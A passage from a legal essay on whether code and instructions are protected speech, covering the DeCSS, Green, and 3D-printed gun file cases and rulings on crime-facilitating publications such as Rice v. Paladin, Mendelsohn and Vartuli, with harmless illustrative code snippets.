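That defence works only as long as explaining a method really differs from supplying a tool, and Newman noticed that the difference might not last. In another footnote, he mentioned experimental programs that turned English descriptions into source code, and he predicted that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people. He used this to show that programs are speech, but it also complicates his reasoning about function, because AI models now routinely do what he described. Such a model can turn a precise English account of a decryption method into a working program without the user understanding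 it. The State Department restricted Bernstein's English instructions for Snuffle in the 1990s, when a person still had to do the programming. A court that followed Newman today would have to decide how little work can be left to the reader before instructions count as a tool.

### Instant copying and narrower means

Newman applied intermediate scrutiny and had no doubt that preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest and unrelated to suppressing ideas. He spent longer on whether Congress could have prevented that access while restricting less speech.

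Intermediate scrutiny did not require the posting ban to be absolutely necessary. Newman agreed that one could argue it wasn't, since the government could instead punish the people who used DeCSS unlawfully and leave publishers alone.

He was also persuaded by how fast copies spread. Someone who unlocks a DVD has usually bought it, so the studio loses sales only when the buyer sends the film to other people. Once DeCSS is on a website, anyone in the world can download it and pass it on before a court can act. Newman observed that Corley had not suggested a way to prevent that distribution while leaving the informative part of the code online.

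Two law professors, Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig, suggested in a brief supporting Corley that Congress could have tried a less restrictive approach for DVDs, similar to a 1992 law on digital audio recorders. That law required manufacturers to build in a system that allowed a first copy but blocked copies of copies. Newman answered that Corley had presented no evidence at trial that such a system was feasible for films sent over the internet. Even if the government has the burden of justifying its law, he wrote, the challenger must produce enough evidence to put the less restrictive alternative genuinely in dispute.

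This made the test easier for the government to meet than Martin's version in *Junger*. Martin had said the government must prove that a rule would directly reduce the harm, though he never applied that test. Newman accepted that a ban on posting DeCSS plainly served the government's interest, and did not require the studios to show how much piracy an order against one website would prevent when hundreds of others had posted the same program.

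Corley also argued that the ban prevented fair use, the lawful copying of parts of a work for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Newman noted that Corley did not claim to be making fair use of any film himself, and wrote that others could quote from the screenplay or record the screen with a camcorder. He added that no court had held that fair users are entitled to the most convenient method or the best picture quality.

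Newman wrote that judges had to accept either some loss of communication or some unlawful decryption, and that the choice was a matter of policy for Congress. The court upheld the whole injunction, including the ban on links. That same month, a California appeals court had refused, on First Amendment grounds, to order a website operator to remove DeCSS under the state's trade secrets law. Newman declined to follow that decision, and the California Supreme Court reversed it in 2003.

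### *Reed* and *City of Austin*

When Newman decided that the ban was content-neutral, he relied on earlier Supreme Court cases that made the government's purpose the main consideration. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), judges must look at the text of the law first. If the text distinguishes between messages, strict scrutiny applies, even if the government's reasons are innocent.

*Reed* was about an Arizona town that sorted signs into 23 categories and treated political and ideological signs better than temporary signs directing people to events such as church services. The Court held that these rules were content-based. It said that some laws discriminate openly by subject, while others do so more subtly by "defining regulated speech by its function or purpose". That phrase seemed to cast doubt on *Corley*, because the DMCA defines forbidden tools by what their makers designed them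 to do, and Newman's whole argument had been about function.

The worry comes partly from two meanings of "function." A campaign sign's function is to persuade its readers, so a rule about that function is a rule about the message, whereas DeCSS's function is to unscramble a disk, which it does whether or not anyone reads the code. Still, *Reed* did not draw this distinction, and a challenger could fairly argue that a law describing code by its function is content-based on its face.

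In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) made that argument much harder. Austin let businesses digitise signs that advertised something on the same site, but not billboards that advertised something elsewhere. Two billboard companies challenged the rule, and an appeals court agreed that it was content-based, because an official had to read a sign to know which category it fell into.

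The Supreme Court reversed. In the opinion, available on the legal website FindLaw, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for five justices that a rule can require officials to read speech and still be content-neutral. A billboard's message mattered only for determining whether the billboard was in the same place as the thing it advertised. She also narrowed the phrase from *Reed*, writing that a law that takes account of function or purpose is not always content-based. But a legislature may not disguise a rule about subject matter by describing the speech's purpose, such as by replacing "political signs" with signs "designed to influence the outcome of an election".

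Under this approach, a court should ask whether "designed to circumvent" is a disguised reference to a subject. Corley's article suggests that it is not, since the article and DeCSS dealt with the same subject and only DeCSS was a circumvention tool. On that reasoning, *Corley* is consistent with *Reed*. But Sotomayor also wrote in *City of Austin* that an impermissible motive can make a neutrally worded law content-based, so challengers could point to any evidence that legislators wanted to silence a debate about security flaws. A judge could also accept *City of Austin* but doubt that its reasoning extends to code, because what a program does depends entirely on what its author wrote, while a billboard's location is independent of what the sign says. Three justices dissented even in the simpler case of billboards.

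### *Green* and what the government conceded

The federal appeals court in Washington applied *City of Austin* to the DMCA eight months later. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a textbook on security research with examples of code that could bypass digital locks. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device, NeTVCR, and publish its code. The device would defeat a system that stops people from copying digital video on its way to a screen. Both men asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would protect them from the DMCA while their lawsuit continued.

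Judge David Tatel ruled against the plaintiffs in December 2022 in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, reproduced on FindLaw. The government did not dispute in its brief that writing and sharing circumvention code is speech, and at the hearing its lawyer agreed that code is "expressive" if someone writes it for people to read. Tatel therefore did not need to decide whether the First Amendment covered Huang's code, and he left the question open, though he noted that the other appeals courts to consider the issue had treated such code as speech.

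The government also conceded that Green could lawfully publish his book, even if it contained enough code for a reader to piece together a circumvention tool. Green therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution, so he lacked standing to obtain the injunction. The State Department had drawn a similar line between Karn's book and his disk. The trial judge in *Green* had distinguished the book by its purpose, reasoning that Green would write and market it to teach people. Corley might have claimed the same purpose for his article, but he had posted a complete program that readers could download and run, and he told them that it could copy DVDs.

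That left Huang's case, in which Tatel held that the DMCA was content-neutral and called *City of Austin*, a case about billboards, "virtually dispositive". He reasoned that officials may have to read code to find out what it does, but the DMCA gives them no reason to consider anything else the code communicates. He thought Huang's case was easier than *City of Austin* because Austin had regulated signs as speech, whereas the DMCA regulates code for its function, a point on which he quoted *Corley*.

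Tatel then found that the Act easily passed intermediate scrutiny. The Copyright Office had concluded that NeTVCR would let people record almost anything that a modern television can display and put it online. Huang had spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny and, according to Tatel, offered no meaningful response to the government's evidence. Because Huang had asked only for temporary relief, the court decided that he was unlikely to win and left the final decision for later. *Green* therefore confirms Newman's reasoning that a law aimed at what code does is content neutral. Corley had offered no evidence that a narrower restriction would work, and *Green* adds little on that question because Huang hardly argued it.

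Huang never got a final ruling on his own code, because he and Green abandoned their as-applied claims and attacked the Act as a whole. The same appeals court rejected that facial challenge on August 2, 2024 (Free State Foundation, 2024). Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* explains that the judges saw the ban on circumvention as a rule about conduct, outside the First Amendment. The Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief in the case, adds that they compared the ban to an ordinary trespass law. That comparison fits someone who breaks a digital lock better than someone who publishes code for breaking one. To restrict the publisher, a government still needs Newman's argument that it is regulating only what the code does.

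## What have the 3D-printed gun cases settled?

Litigation over 3D-printed guns has settled very little about free speech. Since 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has fought the federal government and several states over whether it may post gun-making files online. No appeals court in those cases has decided whether the files are speech or whether a government may ban their publication. The most important ruling came in February 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. It held that anyone who challenges a restriction on code must first show that the code is being used to express something.

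### The Liberator files

A 3D printer follows a computer file to build an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic. Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a 2026 article in the University of Richmond's law and technology journal, describes his goal as making the state's power to regulate firearms technologically irrelevant. In May 2013, Wilson released files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

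Within days, the State Department asked Wilson to take the files down. It relied on the arms export regulations it had once applied to Bernstein's encryption program. Those regulations cover technical data about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wilson complied, but other websites kept copies online. In 2015 his company sued, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members wanted the files.

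Judge Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge in Austin, denied a preliminary injunction that August. *Cody Wilson Denied Requested Injunction in His Ongoing 3D Printed Gun Lawsuit*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, reports that Pitman did not think Wilson had made a strong enough case under either the First or the Second Amendment. For the purposes of the motion, Pitman treated the files as speech, but he considered the export rule content-neutral and thought it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny.

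The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld his decision two to one in September 2016 without saying who was likely to win on free speech. The majority considered only the harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision. It reasoned that nobody could get the files back if the company posted them and the government later won, whereas keeping them offline would only delay the company if it later won. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* misreported this as a ruling on the Constitution.

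The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the courts had used the wrong test for an injunction and misjudged the interests at stake. Its criticism had merit, because courts usually treat even a short loss of free speech as an irreparable injury, and nearly anything published online is hard to withdraw. Under the majority's reasoning, the government could often silence a speaker for the length of a lawsuit by pointing to a serious harm, without showing that its rule was lawful.

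Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the State Department had stretched the word "export" to cover Americans who post lawful, unclassified information on the internet. She thought the company would probably win because the rule was content-based and imposed a prior restraint. The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and in January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to take it. Pitman and Jones each chose a level of scrutiny and reached opposite results, but neither view became the law of the circuit.

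### The settlement and the states' lawsuit

The Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in June 2018, agreeing to remove the files from the munitions list and to let the company publish them in the meantime. The company reopened its downloads on the last weekend of July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on July 30, and the next day Judge Robert Lasnik, a federal trial judge in Seattle, issued a temporary order blocking the release. *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren't Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules* (Vanian, 2018) reported that he extended the order in August for the rest of the lawsuit.

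Lasnik's order restored the export controls but was not the general ban that title suggests. Americans could still give files to one another by other means, and Defense Distributed began mailing USB drives to its customers. According to Fortune (2018), the states argued that the government had skipped a required procedure and had violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. They did not base their case on free speech. The Cato Institute complained that the states kept confusing downloading a file with making an illegal, undetectable gun, and said that the files had been easy to find online for years.

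Lasnik ruled for the states in November 2019. Two months later, the administration tried again with formal regulations that moved most civilian firearms, and the files for making them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked the part covering gun files, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, which led the lawsuit.

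In April 2021 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The majority held that the law barring courts from reviewing decisions to add items to the munitions list also bars them from reviewing decisions to remove items. The judges did not rule on the First Amendment. Regulation of the files passed to the Commerce Department.

### What the Commerce Department still controls

The Commerce Department's export rules contain the published exclusion, so on their own they would have left Defense Distributed free to post its files. The department therefore wrote an exception, section 734.7(c) of its regulations. It keeps a gun file under export control, even after someone has published it, if the file meets three conditions:

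- It is for producing a complete firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism).
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format.
- It is ready for insertion into a 3D printer or another machine that can use it to make the part.

The last condition separates two kinds of file. For example, the code below is a design file for a square coaster, written in OpenSCAD, a language for describing shapes.

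```
// a square coaster, in millimetres
cube([90, 90, 4]);
```

A printer cannot use that file directly. A program called a slicer first has to convert it into instructions for the machine. These four lines would print the outline of the coaster's bottom layer, starting from one corner:

```
G1 X90 Y0 E3
G1 X90 Y90 E6
G1 X0 Y90 E9
G1 X0 Y0 E12
```

Each line moves the print head to the point given by X and Y while the printer feeds in plastic. E is the total length of plastic it has fed in so far. The Commerce rule would cover a file like this one if the object were a gun. It would not cover the design file, although a slicer converts a design file into a file like this one in a few clicks.

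The exception shows that the department chose to adopt the published exclusion and can narrow it for a particular kind of file. No appeals court appears to have decided whether this narrowing is constitutional.

### New Jersey's law

New Jersey acted before the Commerce rule took effect. In July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for use by the state's residents and threatened to sue it for negligence and public nuisance. He also urged the company's internet providers to drop it. That November the legislature made it a second-degree crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. Second-degree crimes ordinarily carry five to ten years in prison.

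The statute covers "computer-aided design files" and other code or instructions, stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun. It goes further than the Commerce rule. It names design files, which a printer cannot use directly, and covers magazines and other components as well as complete guns and receivers. It also applies to files sent by post, not just those on a website. "Distribute" includes sharing, displaying and advertising, whether or not anyone pays.

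Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away people abroad and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. By then it had challenged New Jersey's actions in court. A trial judge dismissed the case in September 2023, and the Third Circuit unanimously affirmed on February 12, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Krause.

### How the Third Circuit reread the older cases

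Defense Distributed had argued in the trial court that all computer code is protected expression, relying on *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley*. Krause replied that those three cases do not establish that rule.

She began with *Bernstein*, an opinion the Ninth Circuit later withdrew but that she still found "illuminating". As she read it, the majority called encryption source code expressive because of evidence about how cryptographers used it, for instance to state hypotheses exactly and let colleagues check them. In *Corley*, she noted, the answer depended on whether a programmer was communicating with a computer, an ordinary user or another programmer. On her reading, both cases made First Amendment coverage depend on who was using the code and how.

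She had more difficulty with *Junger*. She wrote that the Sixth Circuit had "paid no mind to actual expressive use" and had extended First Amendment coverage to all source code because people might use it to communicate. She rejected Chief Judge Martin's comparison of source code to a musical score because playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She therefore held that coverage "cannot be assumed". Anyone claiming it must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that communicates ideas in a way that implicates the First Amendment.

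She borrowed an example from Kerr, the critic of *Junger*, to explain why a capacity to teach is not enough. Kerr had observed that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank, and nobody has a First Amendment right to do that. But a robbery is an act, and a file on a website is closer to a written plan for a robbery, which is made of words. Her rule about who must prove coverage has the same problem. She cited a footnote that required people who engage in "assertedly expressive conduct" to show that the First Amendment applies, but the footnote comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case about protesters who wanted to sleep in a Washington park. Defense Distributed and New Jersey disagree partly about whether publishing a file should count as conduct at all.

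Her worry about the opposite rule, that all code is speech from the start, is more persuasive. Under that rule, she reasoned, laws against spreading ransomware and lawsuits over defective software would all raise a First Amendment question. Martin's approach deals with this by letting the government win those cases later, under intermediate scrutiny, while Krause's lets a court dismiss some of them without requiring the government to justify anything.

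### Information and navigational charts

Defense Distributed also argued that its files are information and that information is speech. Blackman (2020), one of its lawyers, had made this argument at length in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*. He stressed that the company challenged only limits on sharing files and made no claim in that litigation about a right to print guns.

The argument relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling data on doctors' prescriptions to drug marketers. The Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Krause called this dictum, a remark the decision did not depend on. The Court then assumed that the data was a mere commodity, and Vermont still lost because it had set out to suppress one side's marketing.

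In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone had illegally recorded a phone call between union leaders, and the Court protected people who passed on the recording. It compared delivering the tape to handing out a pamphlet. Krause thinks the Court protected the delivery because its purpose was to let people hear what had been said. She is right that neither decision makes every transfer of data a form of speech. Defense Distributed can still answer that it also hands over a file and lets the recipient decide what to do with it.

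Krause thought gun files were more like navigational charts. She relied on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about a book on mushrooms, in which the Ninth Circuit called the book pure thought and expression but likened an aeronautical chart to a compass. She also quoted the law professor Robert Post, who explains that charts fall outside the First Amendment because they are offered for people to depend on rather than to think about.

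The chart analogy fits a file that goes straight into a printer, because the person printing it relies on it completely and may not understand any of it. It fits a design file less well, because a designer can open one to study or change the shape. The chart cases were also about liability for crashes caused by faulty charts, which is very different from making it a crime to give someone an accurate chart.

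### The five factors

The Third Circuit held that coverage depends on the facts of each case. Krause named five things for a court to examine: the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

The opinion does not work through an example, but suppose a teacher posts the coaster's design file for a class, and a shop assistant later loads the same file to print coasters for sale.

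| Factor | The teacher's use | The shop's use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Design code that people can read | The same code |
| Use in context | Students read it and change the dimensions | An assistant opens it and clicks "print" |
| Who communicates with whom | A teacher with students | An assistant with a machine |
| Purpose | To explain how to describe a shape | To make coasters |
| What it communicates | How three numbers define a box | Nothing to a person |

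The First Amendment would probably cover the teacher's use and not the shop's, although the file is identical. This distinction works well enough when different people make each use, but a website serves both kinds of visitor at once. Krause did not explain how to classify a single act of publishing that reaches both, or rank the factors.

One sentence of the opinion suggests the threshold may be fairly low. Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent", so code with a real expressive purpose alongside its function might qualify. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code, provided judges find it expressive enough.

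### "May be used" and the missing facts

Defense Distributed also argued that the statute was too vague to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. It conceded that the law clearly covered some of its files, but argued that nobody can tell what "may be used" to program a printer, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another.

Krause rejected this. The statute, she wrote, covers only design files and other digital models, which excludes most code. Of those, it covers only files that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, whatever else they can do. The recipient's skill makes no difference. Whether a file has that ability is a question of fact that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt, so juries will have to decide the hard cases. A slicer can convert a finished design in moments, while a rough sketch might need hours of skilled work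 before anyone could print it. The opinion does not say where between the two a file stops being usable.

Krause's narrow reading of the law saved it from the vagueness challenge but also showed that Defense Distributed's complaint was not specific enough. The company had used the label "digital firearms information" for everything it published, including design files, printer-ready files and plain text about federal gun laws. As Krause read the statute, it does not cover the text files, and the complaint did not identify which of the other files it prohibits. The complaint listed formats such as .stl and .igs without stating which were design files, and it described some files only as "files concerning" the Liberator. Krause wrote that, for all the court could tell, those might be about the pistol's history.

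The complaint gave equally little detail about how the files were expressive. It alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". Krause disregarded this claim, as courts do when a plaintiff states a conclusion without supporting facts. She acknowledged that design files and printer files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, but said that the complaint contained too little information about them for the court to analyze the issue further.

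The dismissal was strict. At this stage a court must accept the facts in a complaint as true, and Defense Distributed had alleged that its files are "mere information stores" that do nothing automatically, and that people use design files to build and manipulate digital models. Another panel might have let the case proceed and asked for evidence later. The Second Amendment Foundation complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on "legal technicalities".

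But the trial judge had told the plaintiffs what information was missing and given them a chance to add it, and they chose not to change their complaint. That choice fits their argument that all code is speech, which would give them little reason to describe each file. They lost as a result, and because the Third Circuit affirmed a dismissal with prejudice, they cannot bring the same claims again. The court also threw out their Second Amendment claim because the complaint did not allege that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun.

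The Third Circuit panel that ruled for New Jersey did not decide whether 3D-printed gun files are speech. It did not choose a level of scrutiny or ask whether the state's law would survive it, and it did not consider whether the law is a prior restraint or covers too much lawful speech. Another publisher could raise all of these questions again with a more detailed complaint about a particular design file. Everytown Law, part of a gun control group that filed a brief supporting New Jersey, therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the distribution of such files. *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) reported that the full court declined on April 10 to rehear the case.

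### A Florida judge adopts the test

The five factors came up in another court within two weeks. On February 6, 2026, California sued CTRLPew, a Florida company whose website links to gun designs, in California state court. CTRLPew responded five days later by suing the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, in federal court in Orlando. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) quotes the company's description of its guides, photos and design files as "expressive works and technical instructions". CTRLPew also objected that California was applying its law to speech created and hosted entirely in Florida, according to AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026).

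The Orlando judge in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* refused temporary relief on February 27. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, the judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and adopted the five factors, but found too few facts in the pleadings to apply them. Two publishers have now lost at an early stage under this test, both for lack of detail, and no court has yet used it to decide whether a particular gun file is speech.

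CTRLPew could still supply the detail. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) adds another company and two more people as plaintiffs.

### The request for Supreme Court review

Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10, 2026, raising two questions, one of which is where the case belongs. The case began in Texas, where a trial judge transferred the claims against New Jersey to that state in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful in 2022, in an opinion by Edith Jones, who had dissented in 2016. But the case files had already reached New Jersey, and the federal trial court there refused to return the case. The Third Circuit approved the refusal. If the Supreme Court ordered the case returned to Texas, the Third Circuit's ruling on code would probably be vacated along with its judgment, and the Court would not need to discuss the First Amendment.

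The other question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Defense Distributed wants the Court to adopt the order of analysis in *Junger*, under which courts first decide whether the First Amendment covers the code and then consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The company points out that threats and incitement can have harmful practical effects, yet the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then asks when the government may punish them. The comparison is imperfect, since a threat takes effect only through a listener's mind, whereas a printer can follow a file without understanding it. The company answers that its files do nothing until people add software, materials and judgment.

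The company also notes that the Court extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games when governments wanted less protection for them. Krause's point about music applies here, because a film or a game communicates with its audience whenever anyone uses it. A stronger argument is that the five factors could make suing expensive, because a publisher may need something like an expert's report on an unfamiliar technology before it can begin to gather evidence. The burden would fall hardest on small publishers and on the newest formats.

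*Junger* and the Third Circuit's ruling conflict, but more narrowly than Defense Distributed claims. *Junger* was about source code, and the government had conceded that scholars can use it to communicate. Krause left undecided whether gun designs resemble source code. The company also assumes that its files are "communicative", which she found the complaint had not shown.

The Third Circuit gave two reasons for dismissal. The plaintiffs had not shown that their code was expressive, and they had not explained which of their files New Jersey's law forbids them to share. A Supreme Court ruling that all communicative code is speech would not fix the second problem. Although Defense Distributed calls the case an ideal one for settling the question, a justice who wanted to resolve the conflict might prefer to wait for a publisher with a clearer complaint.

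New Jersey waived its right to respond, but on September 24 the Court asked it for a response. The Court normally does this before agreeing to hear a case, though it still turns down most of the petitions for which it requests a response. The state filed its brief opposing review on November 25. As of December 2, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) showed no decision on whether the Court will take the case.

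## When do instructions lose free speech protection?

A publisher can lose First Amendment protection for instructions even when nobody doubts that they are speech. In the clearest example, a court refused to protect a printed book because its publisher meant to help murderers. Courts have also refused to protect a bookmaking program on a floppy disk, because it was a tool for committing a crime, and a program that gave currency traders buy and sell signals, because its seller told customers to follow them without thinking. A government that wanted to punish someone for releasing a dangerous AI model would need to show that one of these reasons applied, or make a different argument.

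### Incitement and assistance

Defendants in such cases usually turn first to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had given a speech at a rally. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *Petitioner Cases* (2025). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

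The test protects a speaker who says the public should rise up one day, but not one who tells an angry crowd to burn down the house across the street. In the first case, listeners have time to think, and other people have time to argue with them.

Instructions fit the *Brandenburg* test badly. A manual can explain how to commit a crime without urging anyone to do it, and a reader may not use it for years. If the test governed every manual, a publisher could safely sell almost any of them, because few people commit a crime right after reading.

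### The contract killer's manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to get $2 million that Trevor had won in a settlement over injuries that left him paralysed. Perry had prepared by reading *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a book published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

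Paladin formally conceded that it had intended the book as a training manual for professional murderers, according to *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, an edited version of the appeal ruling (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). It argued that the First Amendment protected the book anyway. The trial judge, Alexander Williams, agreed and dismissed the lawsuit. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he reasoned that Paladin would have had to intend Perry to buy the book and kill the victims immediately, but about a year had passed.

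The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, unanimously reversed his decision in November 1997. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, but that Paladin had published step-by-step directions, with photographs and diagrams, so thorough that the instructor might as well have been standing beside the killer. The law also punishes people who use words to plan a crime together or to offer money for one. Luttig also relied on a 1982 case, *United States v. Barnett*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that someone who publishes instructions for making illegal drugs has no automatic First Amendment defence to a charge of aiding and abetting.

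Paladin gave a method to people who already had reasons to commit a crime, whereas a speaker who incites a crowd supplies the reason. In Luttig's view, the year's delay therefore did not matter.

Luttig limited the ruling, writing that in some contexts the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information. That protection does not extend to a publisher whose purpose is to assist crime, even if it sells to the general public. Luttig was more confident of this because Paladin's audience was so narrow. He wrote that the book's promotional description and single-minded content left it "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals", in a passage that Frissell (1997) posted to a mailing list as *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*.

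Broadcasters and publishers feared liability whenever someone copied a crime from a film. Luttig answered that a copycat misuses the film, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as its publisher intended. The court was confident that Paladin had no absolute defence "in at least these circumstances" (Los Angeles Times, 1997). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, which left the relatives free to pursue their claim.

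Paladin's lawyer complained that the judges had singled out the book because they disliked it. That criticism has some merit for the passages in which Luttig weighed the book's value, since another judge could find just as little value in some other unpopular manual. It is weaker against the ruling as a whole, because Paladin had conceded its intent. Because of that concession, *Rice* offers little guidance on how much evidence a court should demand when a publisher denies wanting to help anyone commit a crime.

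The ruling also does not automatically apply to others who publish the same text. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and free speech specialist, said in a talk at Harvard that a web search had turned up about eight copies of *Hit Man*, according to the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*. Someone who posted a copy to protest the lawsuit would have had a very different purpose from Paladin's.

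### The bomb-making statute

Congress also made the publisher's state of mind decisive when it passed a law on bomb-making information in 1999. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code applies to anyone who teaches people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or who distributes information about them. Weapons of mass destruction include biological and chemical ones. The section creates two crimes:

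- A person may not distribute the information, even to the public at large, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
- A person may not give the information to someone while knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

Someone who writes a chemistry textbook and realises that some unknown reader might build a bomb commits neither crime. Knowledge is enough only if it concerns a particular recipient's plans. But prosecutors do not have to show that an attack was imminent or likely, which *Brandenburg* would require.

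Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty under this section after bomb-making instructions appeared on his site. Because of his plea, no judge had to decide how the First Amendment applied to the instructions.

### The bookmaker's program

Martin Mendelsohn and Robert Bentsen sold the Sports Office Accounting Program (SOAP), software that tracked bets, point spreads and customers' balances, calculated changing odds, and let the user erase every record quickly. They mailed a copy from Las Vegas to a California policeman posing as a bookmaker. A jury convicted them under a federal law against sending gambling equipment across state lines, and they received three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990).

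Mendelsohn had asked the trial judge to instruct the jury, almost in the words of *Brandenburg*, that it could convict only if he meant the program to incite a lawless act that was likely to occur. Canby held that the judge had rightly refused, because that instruction required some evidence that the defendant's speech was informational and not closely tied to a specific crime. An earlier panel had allowed a First Amendment defence for a man who gave seminars on questionable tax shelters but did not set any up himself. Mendelsohn and Bentsen, however, had supplied "computerized directions for functional use in an illegal activity" rather than explaining legal loopholes or campaigning for gambling reform. They also knew that most of their customers were illegal bookmakers.

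Canby did not deny that SOAP might be speech, but he wrote that it was "too instrumental in and intertwined with" criminal activity to keep free speech protection.

Canby's reasoning depends less than Luttig's on what the sellers wanted. The gambling law required only that they knowingly send the equipment, and Canby declined to require that they also intend to break the law. He focused on how closely the product fitted the crime. The defendants warned that the government could then ban anything a bookmaker uses, from pencils to coffeemakers. Canby replied that SOAP was far more narrowly designed for bookmaking, and that its few lawful uses by large bettors did not protect it. He compared its erase function to flash paper, which burns instantly. Magicians use flash paper for tricks, and bookmakers use it to destroy their records during a police raid. A person may not send it across state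 lines for use in illegal gambling.

A program can gain lawful uses without changing. Mendelsohn and Bentsen had tried to sell SOAP to legal bookmakers and found no buyers. Sports betting is now legal in most American states, so a court today would probably find many lawful customers for the same program. Canby did not say how many would be enough.

### Signals to obey without thinking

In the third ruling, the customers had committed no crime. Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold versions of Recurrence, a program that used currency prices to signal when traders should buy or sell, for between $1,500 and $4,500. AVCO advertised that one account had grown by 833 per cent a year, without disclosing that the trades were simulated. Customers who followed the signals lost money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of these markets, sued over the false claims and AVCO's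 failure to register as a trading adviser.

The false claims were easy to deal with, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The registration requirement was harder, because a duty to register before publishing is a prior restraint if the publication is protected speech. In the Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), Judge Robert Sack held that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not protected speech.

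He relied heavily on the marketing. AVCO told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and warned that they needed a "lack of ego". It had even argued at trial that the evidence of losses was flawed because some users had not obeyed the program. Sack concluded that the signals were meant to "induce action without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". A toy version shows what he had in mind:

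```python
price = 0.71               # dollars per Swiss franc
signal = "buy" if price < 0.75 else "sell"
print(signal)              # a person reads this and calls a broker
# send_to_broker(signal)   # or the computer places the order
```

The program prints "buy". The # at the start of the last line disables that line. If a programmer removed the # and connected the program to a broker, the computer would trade without anyone reading the word. Sack thought a customer who always obeyed the screen served the same function as that connection.

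The *Brandenburg* test rests on the assumption that a listener can still refuse, so the state may step in only when the danger is imminent. Sack's reasoning applies when the seller has designed the product so that the user no longer makes that choice. Canby denied SOAP protection without deciding whether it was speech, but Sack put Recurrence outside the First Amendment's coverage, so the government could require AVCO to register without passing any level of scrutiny.

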